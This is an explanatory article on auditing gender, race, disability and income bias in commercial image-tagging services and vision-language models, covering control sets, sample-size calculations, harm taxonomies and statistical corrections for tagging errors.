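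The occupation tags are especially informative because everyone in the portraits has the same job. Google's service tagged Senator Steve Daines as "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard as "television presenter". "Television presenter" was the only occupation tag it gave to women more often than to men. Lockhart notes that Google had already made the names of its occupation tags gender-neutral, but the service still applied them unequally.

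Amazon's service showed a similar pattern, with "attorney" and "executive" for men and "home decor" for women. The decor tag is harder to explain than the hair tags because the portraits have similar backgrounds.

The gap between women and men is even larger for the tag "smile", but it is harder to interpret. Google's service gave the tag to more than 90% of the congresswomen and fewer than 25% of the congressmen. One of the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. By that count, the service gave the tag to at most 29% of the smiling men.

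But that count is uncertain because the researcher found many expressions hard to classify. A smirk might or might not count, and some people showed their teeth without looking happy. Under a stricter definition, far fewer of the men might count as smiling. Schwemmer and colleagues recommend avoiding such ambiguous tags. The evidence from hair colour is better because it is easier to check.

### A false finding about girls

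Google's service applied the tag "girl" to about 5% of the images tweeted by congresswomen and 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. A researcher could easily conclude that congresswomen post more than three times as many pictures of girls, and might not check this because it fits a familiar story about women politicians taking more interest in children.

Google's service tagged some congresswomen's portraits as "girl", although the youngest member pictured was 34. According to Lockhart, none of the three services tagged any congressman as "boy". The "girl" tag therefore doesn't reliably mean that a picture shows a child. If it appears more often on pictures that congresswomen post, they may simply be posting more pictures of themselves and other women.

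The invented example below shows how this could produce the whole difference. Congresswomen and congressmen post the same number of pictures of girls, and the service tags them all correctly. It also wrongly tags 10% of the pictures of adult women as pictures of girls.

| Per 1,000 tweeted pictures | Show a girl | Show an adult woman | Women wrongly tagged "girl" | All "girl" tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
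| Congresswomen | 5 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Congressmen | 5 | 100 | 10 | 15 |

The measured shares are 5% and 1.5%, the same as in the real study, although the two groups post pictures of girls equally often.

The portraits can't show how much of the difference in the Twitter images comes from biased tags, because congresswomen may also post more pictures of children. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that biased tags produced many of the gendered findings from Twitter, while Lockhart says more cautiously that only an audit of the tweeted images could settle the question. To check the tag "girl", researchers could have people look at about 385 images with that tag from each group and count how many show a child.

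The same error can affect studies that aren't about gender. According to Google's tags, Democrats posted more pictures of girls and children than Republicans did. But more of the Democrats were women, so the difference could also come from the service tagging adult women as children. A study comparing parties therefore also needs a gender-bias test if the parties have different shares of women.

### How far the results apply

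Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that Google's tags were too biased to use for studying gender differences in political images. The portraits support this for tags about appearance, occupation and age, but they can't test tags for things they don't show. Among the tags typical of images tweeted by congressmen, the ten most frequent included "vehicle", "technology" and "car", according to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like 'Daddy Knows Best'*. Men may really have posted more pictures of cars. Checking that would require pictures of cars posted by both women and men.

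Using a single occupation makes odd job tags easy to notice, but it doesn't show how the service would tag women and men who work as nurses or bus drivers. Everyone in the portraits is also at least 34 and formally dressed, so the results may not apply to casual pictures of younger people.

Real differences in dress also remain, and men may have received more clothing tags partly because they wear neckties with their suits, and a necktie has its own tag. Even careful matching can't remove every difference. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) trained models to distinguish pictures of women from pictures of men after hiding the person or the background, and found differences even in colour. A more uniform control set makes it less likely that such differences explain a gap in the tags.

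Some of the gaps could also arise because the service limits the number of tags per image. With Google's default cap of 10, the 5.3 tags for physical traits on an average woman's portrait would leave room for fewer than five others. The larger number of appearance tags and the smaller number of occupation tags would then partly be the same finding. The free software that Schwemmer describes in *Package 'imgrec'* lets researchers set the maximum number of results, so they can test this by tagging the portraits again with a much higher cap.

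Competition probably isn't the whole explanation, because Amazon's tags were also biased and its default limit of 1,000 tags leaves plenty of room. The cause makes little difference to a researcher who counts occupation tags, since the tags are missing from women's pictures either way.

The results are also old. Google removed its gender labels in February 2020, so nobody can repeat the identification test in its original form. Barlas and colleagues found that by August 2021 Google's service had also stopped tagging any of the Chicago portraits with "beauty", but it used 14 different hair tags for them, up from 12, and 11 clothing tags, up from 1. Researchers can therefore still test for content bias, but they need to do so on the current version.

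### Repeating the test with CLIP

OpenAI researchers repeated parts of the Congress test with CLIP, which matches pictures to category names. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP identified the gender of every member correctly. That result isn't directly comparable with the 75.5% for Google's service, because CLIP had to assign a gender to each picture, while an object detector can also return nothing.

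The content bias remained with CLIP, which shows that a model can recognise women perfectly and still describe them differently from men. The researchers gave CLIP a combined list of all the tags that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the pictures. CLIP applied "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It applied only four occupation tags more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge".

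Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, also show how much the threshold matters. They gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations and kept those with a probability above either 4% or 0.5%. At 4%, the most likely tags for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. If the probability were split evenly, each occupation would get 0.33%, so the lower threshold lets in tags that score only slightly above an even split.

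The lower threshold changed the results differently for the services' combined tags. "Executive" and "military person", which CLIP had used only for men at 4%, now appeared for both genders. The tags most typical of men became "suit" and "tie", while the appearance tags typical of women remained uncommon for men. Because the measured bias can change with the threshold, researchers should test at the threshold they plan to use and repeat the test if they change it.

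### Building a control set for another project

A good control set contains pictures that are nearly alike except for the characteristic the researcher wants to test, such as gender. The researcher also needs to know each person's group from a source other than the pictures. It helps if the same people appear in the main collection, as in the Congress study. The table lists some options.

| Study | Possible control set | What stays nearly the same | What it can't test |
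|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians in another country | Official parliamentary portraits | Occupation, pose, formal dress | Tags for activities and places |
| Company websites | Staff portraits by one photographer | Employer, lighting, background | Tags for other workplaces |
| Faces in general | Chicago Face Database | Clothing, background, expression | Tags for clothing |
| Public speeches | Speakers at the same podium | Setting, camera angle | Tags for other settings |

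The Chicago Face Database is ready to use, but everyone in it is between 18 and 40, so it is a poor match for a parliament with many older members. It also contains only 52 Asian men and 52 Latino men, too few for precise comparisons between smaller groups.

Even the Congress study was too small to detect moderate content bias. Suppose a service gives a tag to 12 of 110 women (10.9%) and 20 of 430 men (4.7%). The chi-squared test that Schwemmer and colleagues used gives a value of 5.1, below the 6.6 needed for a p-value of 0.01. The test would therefore not flag the tag, although women received it at more than twice the rate of men.

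For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of pictures needed per group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of pictures with the tag in each group. A sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap like the one in the portraits (75.5% versus 85.8%) takes about 227 women and 227 men. Testing many tags at a stricter significance level requires larger samples.

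A test for bias between groups needs far more than one person per group. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues found that FaceNet, a face-recognition model, did worst on Annalena Baerbock, the only woman among the German candidates they studied. They couldn't tell whether the model was biased or her campaign used different kinds of pictures. More pictures of Baerbock wouldn't have helped, because they would still have shown only one woman.

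Before tagging the control set, the researcher should list the tags the study relies on and decide what content to hold constant for each. For "suit", this means recording who is wearing one. Two people should code these details as they would a reference sample. The researcher should tag the control set together with the main collection, using the same settings. Schwemmer and colleagues add that results may even depend on where a researcher uses the service from.

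The same approach works for a vision-language model, with questions in place of tags. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested models that identified perceived gender with at least 95% accuracy. It measured bias in how they judged traits, skills and occupations by subtracting the average result for women from the average for men. With a control set of politicians who are all dressed professionally, a researcher could ask the model whether each person is dressed professionally. Any clear difference between the answers for women and men would be a sign of bias.

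If a tag fails the test, the researcher can drop it or have people code that variable in the main collection. A tag that passes may still be biased in the main collection, because some biases appear only in blurry or crowded pictures. In the Congress study, the gap in identification was about twice as large in the tweeted images as in the portraits. The reference sample from the main collection should therefore include enough women and men to measure precision and recall separately for each.

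Schwemmer and colleagues describe an earlier study of legislators' images that excluded all women and members of ethnic minorities to avoid biased results. They consider this a last resort, because the findings may not apply to the people left out and researchers can't study differences between the groups.

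## What audits found about gender, race, disability and income

The Congress portraits are a good test of how a service handles images of women and men in one profession, but they don't show how it handles images of transgender people, adults with a disability or the contents of a poor family's kitchen. Other audits have covered these subjects, mostly using the versions of the services available between 2018 and 2021. IBM has since closed its service, and Google Cloud announced a new tagging model in August 2024, so the error rates below are out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth testing for.

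### Gender tags on 597 portraits

*Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) analysed the tags that six services returned in 2018 for the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database. It assigned each portrait a gender by whether it had more feminine or more masculine tags, as did the 2021 repeat. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, precision and recall, separates correct from wrong gender tags.

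| Service | Women tagged as women | Women tagged as men | Men tagged as men | Men tagged as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87% | 0% | 23% | 21% |
| Clarifai | 41% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 3% | under 1% | 50% | 0% |
| IBM | 40% | 7% | 41% | 1% |
| Imagga | 0.3% | 59% | 98% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 48% | 98% | 0% |

The remaining portraits had no gender tags, or as many feminine tags as masculine ones.

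Google's and Microsoft's services had almost the same recall for women, but Google's left nearly all the women without a clear gender, while Microsoft's tagged about half of them as men. Neither service could have produced a usable count of women, since women made up only 6% of the portraits to which Google's service gave a clear gender and 3% of those to which Microsoft's did. Google's service left 439 of the 597 portraits without a clear gender, which would have alerted a researcher to the problem, but Microsoft's wrong tags looked like ordinary results.

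Some services also identified gender correctly less often for Black people. Kyriakou and colleagues' regression implies that Clarifai's service gave the right gender to 78% of the Asian people and 60% of the Black people, while IBM's gave it to 44% and 31%. The researchers describe this as using gender tags incorrectly for Black people. However, their regression also counts a missing gender tag as a failure, so it doesn't show how many people the services misgendered.

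### Tags for looks, character and jobs

Three of the services returned tags about people's looks. Imagga gave 98% of the portraits at least one tag such as "attractive" or "cute", and Clarifai did so for 72%. Google's only such tag was "beauty", which it applied to 32 portraits, all of women.

Women's portraits had a larger share of attractiveness tags than men's. Gender explained 44% of the variation in this share between portraits for Clarifai and 13% for Imagga, while race explained much less, 7% and 4% respectively. Clarifai used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women. It gave Black people fewer attractiveness tags than everyone else, and Imagga gave Asian people more.

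Clarifai's service was also the only one with many tags for character, which it used more for men. It applied "intelligence" to 55 portraits, 53 of them of men, or 18% of the men and less than 1% of the women. A reference sample wouldn't help validate this tag, because nobody can judge intelligence from a portrait of someone with a neutral expression and a grey T-shirt. Coders who agreed with the tag might only share the stereotype.

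The largest gap between groups was in IBM's tags for jobs and social roles, such as "actor" and "scientist". The regression implies that the service gave at least one such tag to 49 of the 104 Black women and 44 of the 93 White men, but to only 3 of the 93 Black men. Comparing all men with all women (29% and 38%), or all Black people with all White people (26% and 39%), would have hidden most of this gap. An audit therefore needs enough pictures to compare combinations of gender and race.

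### The same people in a wedding shop and a garage

Real photographs rarely have a plain white background, and the setting can affect what a service returns about a person. For *To "See" is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) cut the 597 people out of their portraits and pasted each onto eight backgrounds, making 4,776 new pictures. They sent these to five services in December 2019. The table shows how many women and men three of the services found. The correct count for each background is 307 women and 290 men.

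| Background | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 329 women, 67 men | 128 women, 359 men | 127 women, 141 men |
| Wedding dress shop | 9 women, 46 men | 370 women, 115 men | none |
| Baby nursery | 40 women, 148 men | 217 women, 325 men | 60 women, 86 men |
| Mechanic's garage | 0 women, 208 men | 17 women, 404 men | none |
| Sports bar | 31 women, 43 men | 250 women, 307 men | none |

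Clarifai's service identified 370 women when people were shown in a wedding dress shop, but only 17 when the same people were shown in a garage. Researchers using such tags to study where politicians have their pictures taken could conclude that women avoid workshops, even if women visit them as often as men do.

IBM's service mostly stopped using gender tags, and it used none on five of the eight backgrounds. Services return a limited number of tags, so tags for the background probably displaced tags for the person. IBM's service returned the most gender tags on the nursery background, which it hardly ever recognised.

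Barlas and colleagues report that backgrounds hindered gender recognition in IBM's, Imagga's and Microsoft's services. Amazon's service arguably belongs with them, because its F1 score for women fell on all eight backgrounds. In most of these cases, the services omitted gender tags rather than assigning wrong ones.

Barlas and colleagues probably reused the 2018 tags for the plain portraits, because the counts are identical to the 2018 counts for all five services. If so, some of the difference between the plain portraits and those with backgrounds could come from changes to the services between 2018 and December 2019. Comparisons between two backgrounds, such as the shop and the garage, don't have this problem.

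It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from stereotypes. Crowd workers in the United States rated each background from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The median rating was 0 for the wedding dress shop and 9 for the garage, so Clarifai's results for those two fit the stereotype. But Clarifai found more women in the sports bar (rated 7) than in the nursery (rated 4). There was only one picture of each kind of place, so lighting, colours or a single object could explain some of the differences.

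Backgrounds affected some groups' tags more than others'. On six of the eight backgrounds, Clarifai's tags changed more for Black people than for at least one other racial group. Amazon's tags changed more for women than for men on every background, partly because it had given most of the women a gender tag on the plain portraits but had not done so for most of the men, so the women had more tags to lose.

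### Portraits with no tag for a person

Many researchers would use a tag such as "person" to find pictures of people. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021), in *Person, Human, Neither*, counted how many of the 597 plain portraits each service left without such a tag. Amazon's and Microsoft's services tagged everyone as a person. IBM's missed 1 portrait, Imagga's 8, Clarifai's 12 and Google's 492. Two of the 12 portraits that Clarifai's service missed, both of Black people, had the tag "no person".

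| Group | Portraits | No tag for a person from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Latina women | 56 | 56 (100%) |
| Asian women | 57 | 56 (98%) |
| White women | 90 | 86 (96%) |
| Black women | 104 | 91 (88%) |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 (77%) |
| Black men | 93 | 68 (73%) |
| White men | 93 | 64 (69%) |
| Latino men | 52 | 31 (60%) |

Google's service left a larger share of portraits untagged for Latina women than for any other group, and it did better on Black women than on other women. The poster reports that Black women had the highest error rates, but they had the most untagged portraits only because the database contains more Black women than any other group. The gap between women (94%) and men (70%) is much clearer than any gap by race.

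The poster gives no date for the test, but it must have taken place before August 2021, because by then Google's service no longer returned "person" for any of these portraits.

Barlas and colleagues discuss the missing "person" tags as a form of dehumanisation, but the cause may be the limit on the number of tags. Google's service gave the tag "face" to 586 of the 597 portraits. Kyriakou and colleagues print its tags for three of them, and each list has ten tags, mostly parts of the face such as "chin" and "eyebrow". Ten is the service's default maximum, so "person" may have been the eleventh tag. Whatever the cause, a researcher who counted people by that tag would have missed them. Raising the limit or also accepting "face" might have solved most of the problem.

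### Transgender and non-binary people

The Chicago Face Database includes only two genders. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) used 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. The researchers chose clear pictures of a single face, which are easier to analyze than most Instagram pictures. The table shows how often each company's face analysis, a separate product from tagging, gave the right gender.

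| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| #man | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| #transwoman | 91% | 77% | 94% | 87% |
| #transman | 62% | 76% | 71% | 73% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. All four products could return only "male" or "female" (or, in Clarifai's case, "masculine" or "feminine"), so none could label these 1,050 pictures correctly, and Scheuerman and colleagues set the accuracy at zero without testing them. Improving the model can't fix this unless the available labels change too.

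Amazon's AI misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time, and the average for the four companies was about 30%. VentureBeat mistakenly reported the 38% figure as the error rate for Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others.

Scheuerman and colleagues also read the tags for 100 pictures per hashtag but did not calculate error rates. The tags often contradicted one another. Microsoft's service tagged a muscular trans man with glasses as both "man" and "woman", and did the same for a woman with long hair in a low-cut red dress. A researcher who searches for "woman" alone would count both pictures, so the rule for combining tags has to cover pictures with both tags.

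Tags and face analysis from the same company can also give different confidence scores for the same gender label. For one picture, Amazon's face analysis gave "female" a score of 0.992, while its tagging gave "female" only 0.612. A study with a threshold of 0.7 would record a woman if it used face analysis, but neither a man nor a woman if it used tags.

Gender also appeared in tags for clothing and occupations. IBM's service returned "halter (women's top)", and several services used feminine words such as "actress" and "starlet". The only masculine versions of neutral words the researchers found were IBM's "muscle man" and "male person". Removing "man" and "woman" from such a vocabulary would leave many gendered words.

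### Soap and spices in rich and poor homes

Tags for objects can be biased too. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's monthly income. In February 2019 they sent pictures of 117 kinds of household item to tagging services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and also tested a model trained only on public data. Human raters judged whether any of the top five tags matched the item.

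On average, the systems were about 10% less accurate for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, though the paper's introduction mistakenly reports a lower error rate for the poorer families. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

All the systems tagged a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food, and their other tags included "cheese", "bread" and "burger". Tags for a picture of soap by a sink in a British home included "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser". The British soap looked different, and its surroundings made it easier to identify.

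DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes, both in the training pictures. First, three popular public collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Second, developers often build such collections by searching the web for English words, and a Flickr search for a Hindi word can return very different pictures from a search for its English translation.

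Some of the gap, however, arises because Dollar Street sorts some pictures by what an object is for. Its "refrigerators" include pots that poorer families use to keep things cool, so a service that correctly returns "pot" for one of these is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled the collection to separate an object's function from its name. A straw mat filed under "bed", for example, now has both the description "object used for sleeping" and the name "straw mat". Testing the services against the new names would show how much of the gap remains.

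The raters may also have affected the result, because they all lived in the United States and may have been less familiar with some of the objects. DeVries and colleagues believe this effect was very small.

The main danger for researchers is in using tags to measure living standards. Suppose 80% of both rich and poor homes have soap, and a service recognises it in 90% of the rich homes that have it but only 70% of the poor homes that do. A researcher relying on the tags would find soap in 72% of rich homes and 56% of poor ones, a false gap of 16 points.

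Researchers can investigate why a service fails by coding how the pictures differ. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. They recorded differences in features such as pose, size, style and whether something blocked the object. The same method would work on a few hundred pictures from a reference sample. If most of the missed objects are partly hidden, for example, the problem may be how people took the photographs rather than where they live.

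### Adults with Down syndrome tagged as children

*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's products on 400 photographs, half of them of people with Down syndrome. The study comes from a 2023 workshop, so its results are older than the 2025 date suggests.

Both tagging services used "child" more often and "adult" less often for people with Down syndrome than for the other group, although the two groups contained similar numbers of children. Age estimates from face analysis showed the same pattern. Clarifai's product estimated that 17 of 51 people with Down syndrome in their twenties were under 20, compared with 2 of 25 in the other group. A study that used these tools to examine how charities or newspapers picture disabled people could therefore count many adults as children.

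Apart from this, Rondina and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups' tags. The tags differed much more by gender. Clarifai gave 316 tags about looks to women and girls and 135 to men and boys, and it used tags about education more often for men and boys.

Both products' face analysis recognised the gender of 85% of the men and boys with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) in the other group. But all their mistakes about the first group involved children and teenagers, so the study gives no evidence that the products fail to recognise adult men with Down syndrome as men.

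The researchers also collected the two groups' pictures from different places, using web searches and stock-photo sites for people with Down syndrome and a collection of pictures of famous people for the others. Famous people may look younger than they are because of make-up or surgery, which would understate the gap in estimated age. Differences in clothing and setting could also have affected the tags. A better test would use photographs of both groups taken in the same way, with their consent.

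### Four harms and five ways to measure them

In these audits, "bias" and "unfairness" refer to several different problems. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish four ways tags can harm a social group's standing.

- *Reifying* a group means treating it as a fixed category that anyone can see, as gender tags do when they assume that everyone looks like either a man or a woman.
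- *Stereotyping* includes tagging women doctors as nurses, but also using correct tags selectively, such as jobs for men and looks for women.
- *Demeaning* a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect, for example by tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume".
- *Erasing* a group means failing to recognise its members or the things that matter to them. A service does this if it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

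Katzman and colleagues also sort existing fairness tests into five approaches, which can give different results for the same tag. Suppose a hospital's website has 200 pictures of women and 200 of men, and staff records show that 50 of the women and 100 of the men are doctors. A service tags 40 of the women and 80 of the men "doctor", and every tag is correct.

| Approach | Question | Answer for "doctor" |
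|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Does the service use tags that the researcher considers unacceptable? | Yes, if the researcher objects to guessing jobs from appearance |
| Distribution | Do women and men get the tag equally often? | No, 20% of women and 40% of men get it |
| Performance | Is the tag equally accurate for women and men? | Yes, recall is 80% and precision is 100% for both |
| Perturbation | Does the tag stay the same if only the person's gender changes? | No, in 100 edited pairs of pictures, 80 men and 65 women get it |
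| Internals | Does the model rely on the right part of the picture? | Outsiders can't check this in a commercial service |

The edited pairs can reveal a bias that the performance test missed. For example, a service may be less likely to tag women as doctors, but if the women doctors at one hospital wear stethoscopes more often than the men, the stethoscopes can raise recall for women enough to hide the bias. In pictures from another hospital, where men and women doctors dress alike, recall would be lower for women.

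For a study of how often the hospital shows women as doctors, performance matters most. The gap between 20% and 40% is real, so a service that removed it would make the study's result wrong. The company that runs the service might still worry about the gap, because people who search for "doctor" would see twice as many men as women.

Katzman and colleagues argue that no single approach is definitive. They say researchers should state which harm they want to measure, because every approach can measure all four harms. Even good accuracy can be a warning sign, because if a service seems to apply gender tags perfectly, the test probably relied on the assumption that gender is always visible.

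Attempts to reduce one harm can also increase another. Giving women fewer of Clarifai's attractiveness tags would reduce the emphasis on women's looks, but Black people already got fewer of these tags, which suggests that the service rated them as less attractive. Dropping the tags altogether would solve both problems, and researchers would lose little because nobody can check such tags. Dropping tags for social groups is much harder to justify because some studies depend on them.

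### Google's block on "gorilla"

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from using that label and promised to fix the problem.

The New York Times tested the app again eight years later with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that it found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the pictures included primates. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, Apple's app didn't label primates either. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon's app applied its labels too broadly.

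The block prevents a deeply insulting mistake and barely inconveniences someone looking for holiday pictures. In a study of wildlife tourism in Rwanda, the same block in a tagging service would remove gorillas, the main attraction, from the data. The New York Times tested photo apps, so its results don't show which tagging services have such a block. Sending a service some clear pictures of primates would show whether it has one.

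Blocking a tag also doesn't show whether the model has improved. The model may still confuse the same pictures and return another tag, such as "animal" or "wildlife", for a photograph of a Black person. An audit that checks only for "gorilla" would miss this error.

### The argument over removing "man" and "woman"

Google made a similar decision, with much greater consequences for research, when it removed "man" and "woman" from its tagging service in February 2020. Frederike Kaltheuner, an expert on AI bias, called the change "very positive" because classifying people as male or female assumes that gender is binary (The Jakarta Post, *Google AI tool to no longer label people in photos*, 2020). Scheuerman also welcomed it and told VentureBeat that decisions about how systems classify people are "inherently political".

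Sasha Costanza-Chock thought the change didn't go far enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) quotes Costanza-Chock's proposal: "All classification tags on humans should be opt-in, consensual, and revokable." This would rule out most of the research in these audits and in the Congress study, since nobody asked the people in the tweeted pictures for permission. It would still allow studies in which people send in their own photographs and agree to the analysis.

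The case for removing gender tags is strongest for people whom the tags misgender. Google's service, for example, had tagged a trans man with long hair, eyeliner and red lipstick as "lady". Using "person" instead avoids this error and doesn't require guessing at an identity that a photograph can't establish.

Google's service no longer tags gender, so researchers who want to count how often a newspaper pictures women have to code gender themselves or use another tool that may misgender people. Katzman and colleagues would call this a conflict between reifying social groups and erasing them. In their example, a picture of suffragists marching is tagged "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are correct but leave out the reason for the march.

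Removing gender tags also makes bias harder to study. Barlas and colleagues had included Google's service in their test with different backgrounds, but had to drop it when Google removed the tags.

Even without gender tags, the remaining tags can still differ by gender. Kyriakou and colleagues found the tag "beauty" only on women's portraits, and the Congress study found a large gender gap in hair tags. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* concludes that removing traces of gender from image datasets is largely infeasible, because they occur throughout the image and a model may need some of them to recognise objects. Someone who compares occupation tags from Google's service may therefore still get biased results, with no gender tag to alert them to the problem.

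Those traces can't replace the missing tags either. Using "hairstyle" to count the women in the Congress portraits would miss nearly half of them, and in a longer study any change in fashion would look like a change in women's representation.

The best policy depends on who uses the tags. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media platform might remove a tag to avoid demeaning people, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional mistake. Researchers are in a position closer to that of the developers, but they can measure the mistakes before publishing.

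### Accuracy and bias in newer models

Vision-language models raise the same conflict, because a model can avoid biased answers by saying less. Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models on news pictures and required each model to explain its answer in two or three sentences. GPT-4o scored the answers for bias from 0 (neutral) to 100 (extremely biased).

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Bias, all questions | Accuracy, gender | Bias, gender |
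|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 86% | 15 | 83% | 19 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 84% | 10 | 86% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71% | 9 | 67% | 11 |
| MAGMA | 48% | 12 | 48% | 18 |

Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest overall bias score of all 15 models. Narayanan and colleagues explain that it avoided stating people's demographic characteristics, which also made its answers less informative. For researchers who need those characteristics, such answers are missing data, like Google's missing gender tags. MAGMA was less accurate and more biased than Qwen2.5-VL, so lower accuracy doesn't guarantee less bias.

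Aya Vision had the highest accuracy on questions about gender, but its answers were among the more biased. Asking a model to briefly explain its answers on the control set, even if the main study doesn't need explanations, can reveal that it is inferring gender from an apron or a toolbox.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used only news pictures from a one-year period. The bias scores also depend on GPT-4o, which may itself have some of the biases it was supposed to detect. To compare a newer model with the older tagging services, researchers could give it the 597 Chicago portraits, ask the same question about each one, and count wrong answers and refusals separately for every combination of gender and race. They could then repeat the test with the people shown in front of a garage and a wedding dress shop, since a model that does well on plain portraits may still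 give different answers when the background changes.

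## Correcting results for tagging errors

The error rates from the Congress study are large enough to turn an equal split into a lopsided one. In the tweeted images, Google's service had a recall of 45.3% for men and 25.8% for women, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 1%. Imagine a collection in which half the images show a man and half show a woman (some show both, and some neither). If $\theta$ is the true share, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of images that get the tag is

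$$p=\theta r+(1-\theta)f$$

For men this is 0.5 × 0.453 + 0.5 × 0.023, or 23.8%. For women it is 0.5 × 0.258 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 13.4%. A researcher who counted the tags would report that men appear in almost 1.8 times as many images as women, although both appear equally often. Collecting more images would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't correct the percentages.

If the researcher knows the error rates, the equation can be solved for the true share:

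$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical tests. It gives (0.238 − 0.023) / (0.453 − 0.023) for men and (0.134 − 0.01) / (0.258 − 0.01) for women, both of which equal 50%.

In practice the researcher has only estimates of the error rates, and the division magnifies any mistake in them. With 500 coded images of women, the measured recall could easily be anywhere from 22% to 30%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 59% down to 43%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is barely higher than the false-positive rate. For rare things, the corrected share can even be negative, as it is when a service tags 0.8% of a collection and its estimated false-positive rate is 1%.

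### Error rates from other pictures

Taking error rates from a published audit instead of having people code a sample of the images is risky. The Congress study tested the same service on two sets of pictures. On the official portraits, recall was 85.8% for men and 75.5% for women, with false-positive rates of 1.8% and about zero. Correcting the tweeted images with those rates gives 26% for men and 18% for women. These figures would look more trustworthy than the raw ones, but they are still far from 50%.

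*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes two assumptions, either of which would justify applying validation results from one image collection to another. *Measurement stability* means that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both collections. *Outcome stability* means that a tag, or a missing tag, is equally good evidence of what an image shows in both. The two assumptions lead to different correction formulas and usually to different answers.

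Suppose the researcher checks the "woman" tag in the collection where half the images show women. There, 96% of tagged images and 43% of untagged images show a woman. In a second collection, only 20% of images show women. The service has the same recall and false-positive rate there, so it tags 6% of all images in that collection. The Rogan-Gladen formula correctly gives 20%. Applying the 96% and 43% from the first collection instead gives 46%, because an untagged image is much less likely to show a woman in the second collection.

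For tags, measurement stability is therefore usually the safer assumption, but it fails if the pictures look different or the service has changed its model. Researchers who draw a random reference sample from their own collection need neither assumption.

### How tagging errors distort regressions

Most studies examine how the content of pictures relates to something else, such as the party of the politician who posted them or the number of likes they got. In these studies, the effect of tagging errors depends on whether the tag is the outcome or a predictor.

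When the tag is the outcome and the error rates are the same in every group, differences between groups shrink. If the true shares in two groups are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the measured difference is

$$p_A-p_B=(r-f)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

With the error rates for women, a real gap of 20 points between two parties would appear as a gap of 5. This is a problem when the aim is to show that a difference is small, though researchers often regard it as harmless because it makes their findings conservative. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which derives the same formula for a problem in drug discovery, points out that ignoring the errors makes it too easy to rule out a meaningful difference.

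If the tag is the predictor, the analysis compares tagged and untagged pictures. Suppose half the pictures show women, and these get 100 more likes on average than the rest. With Google's error rates, 96% of the tagged pictures show a woman, but so do 43% of the untagged ones. The measured effect is then 100 × (0.963 − 0.428), or about 53 likes, which is only roughly half the true effect even though almost all the tagged pictures do show women.

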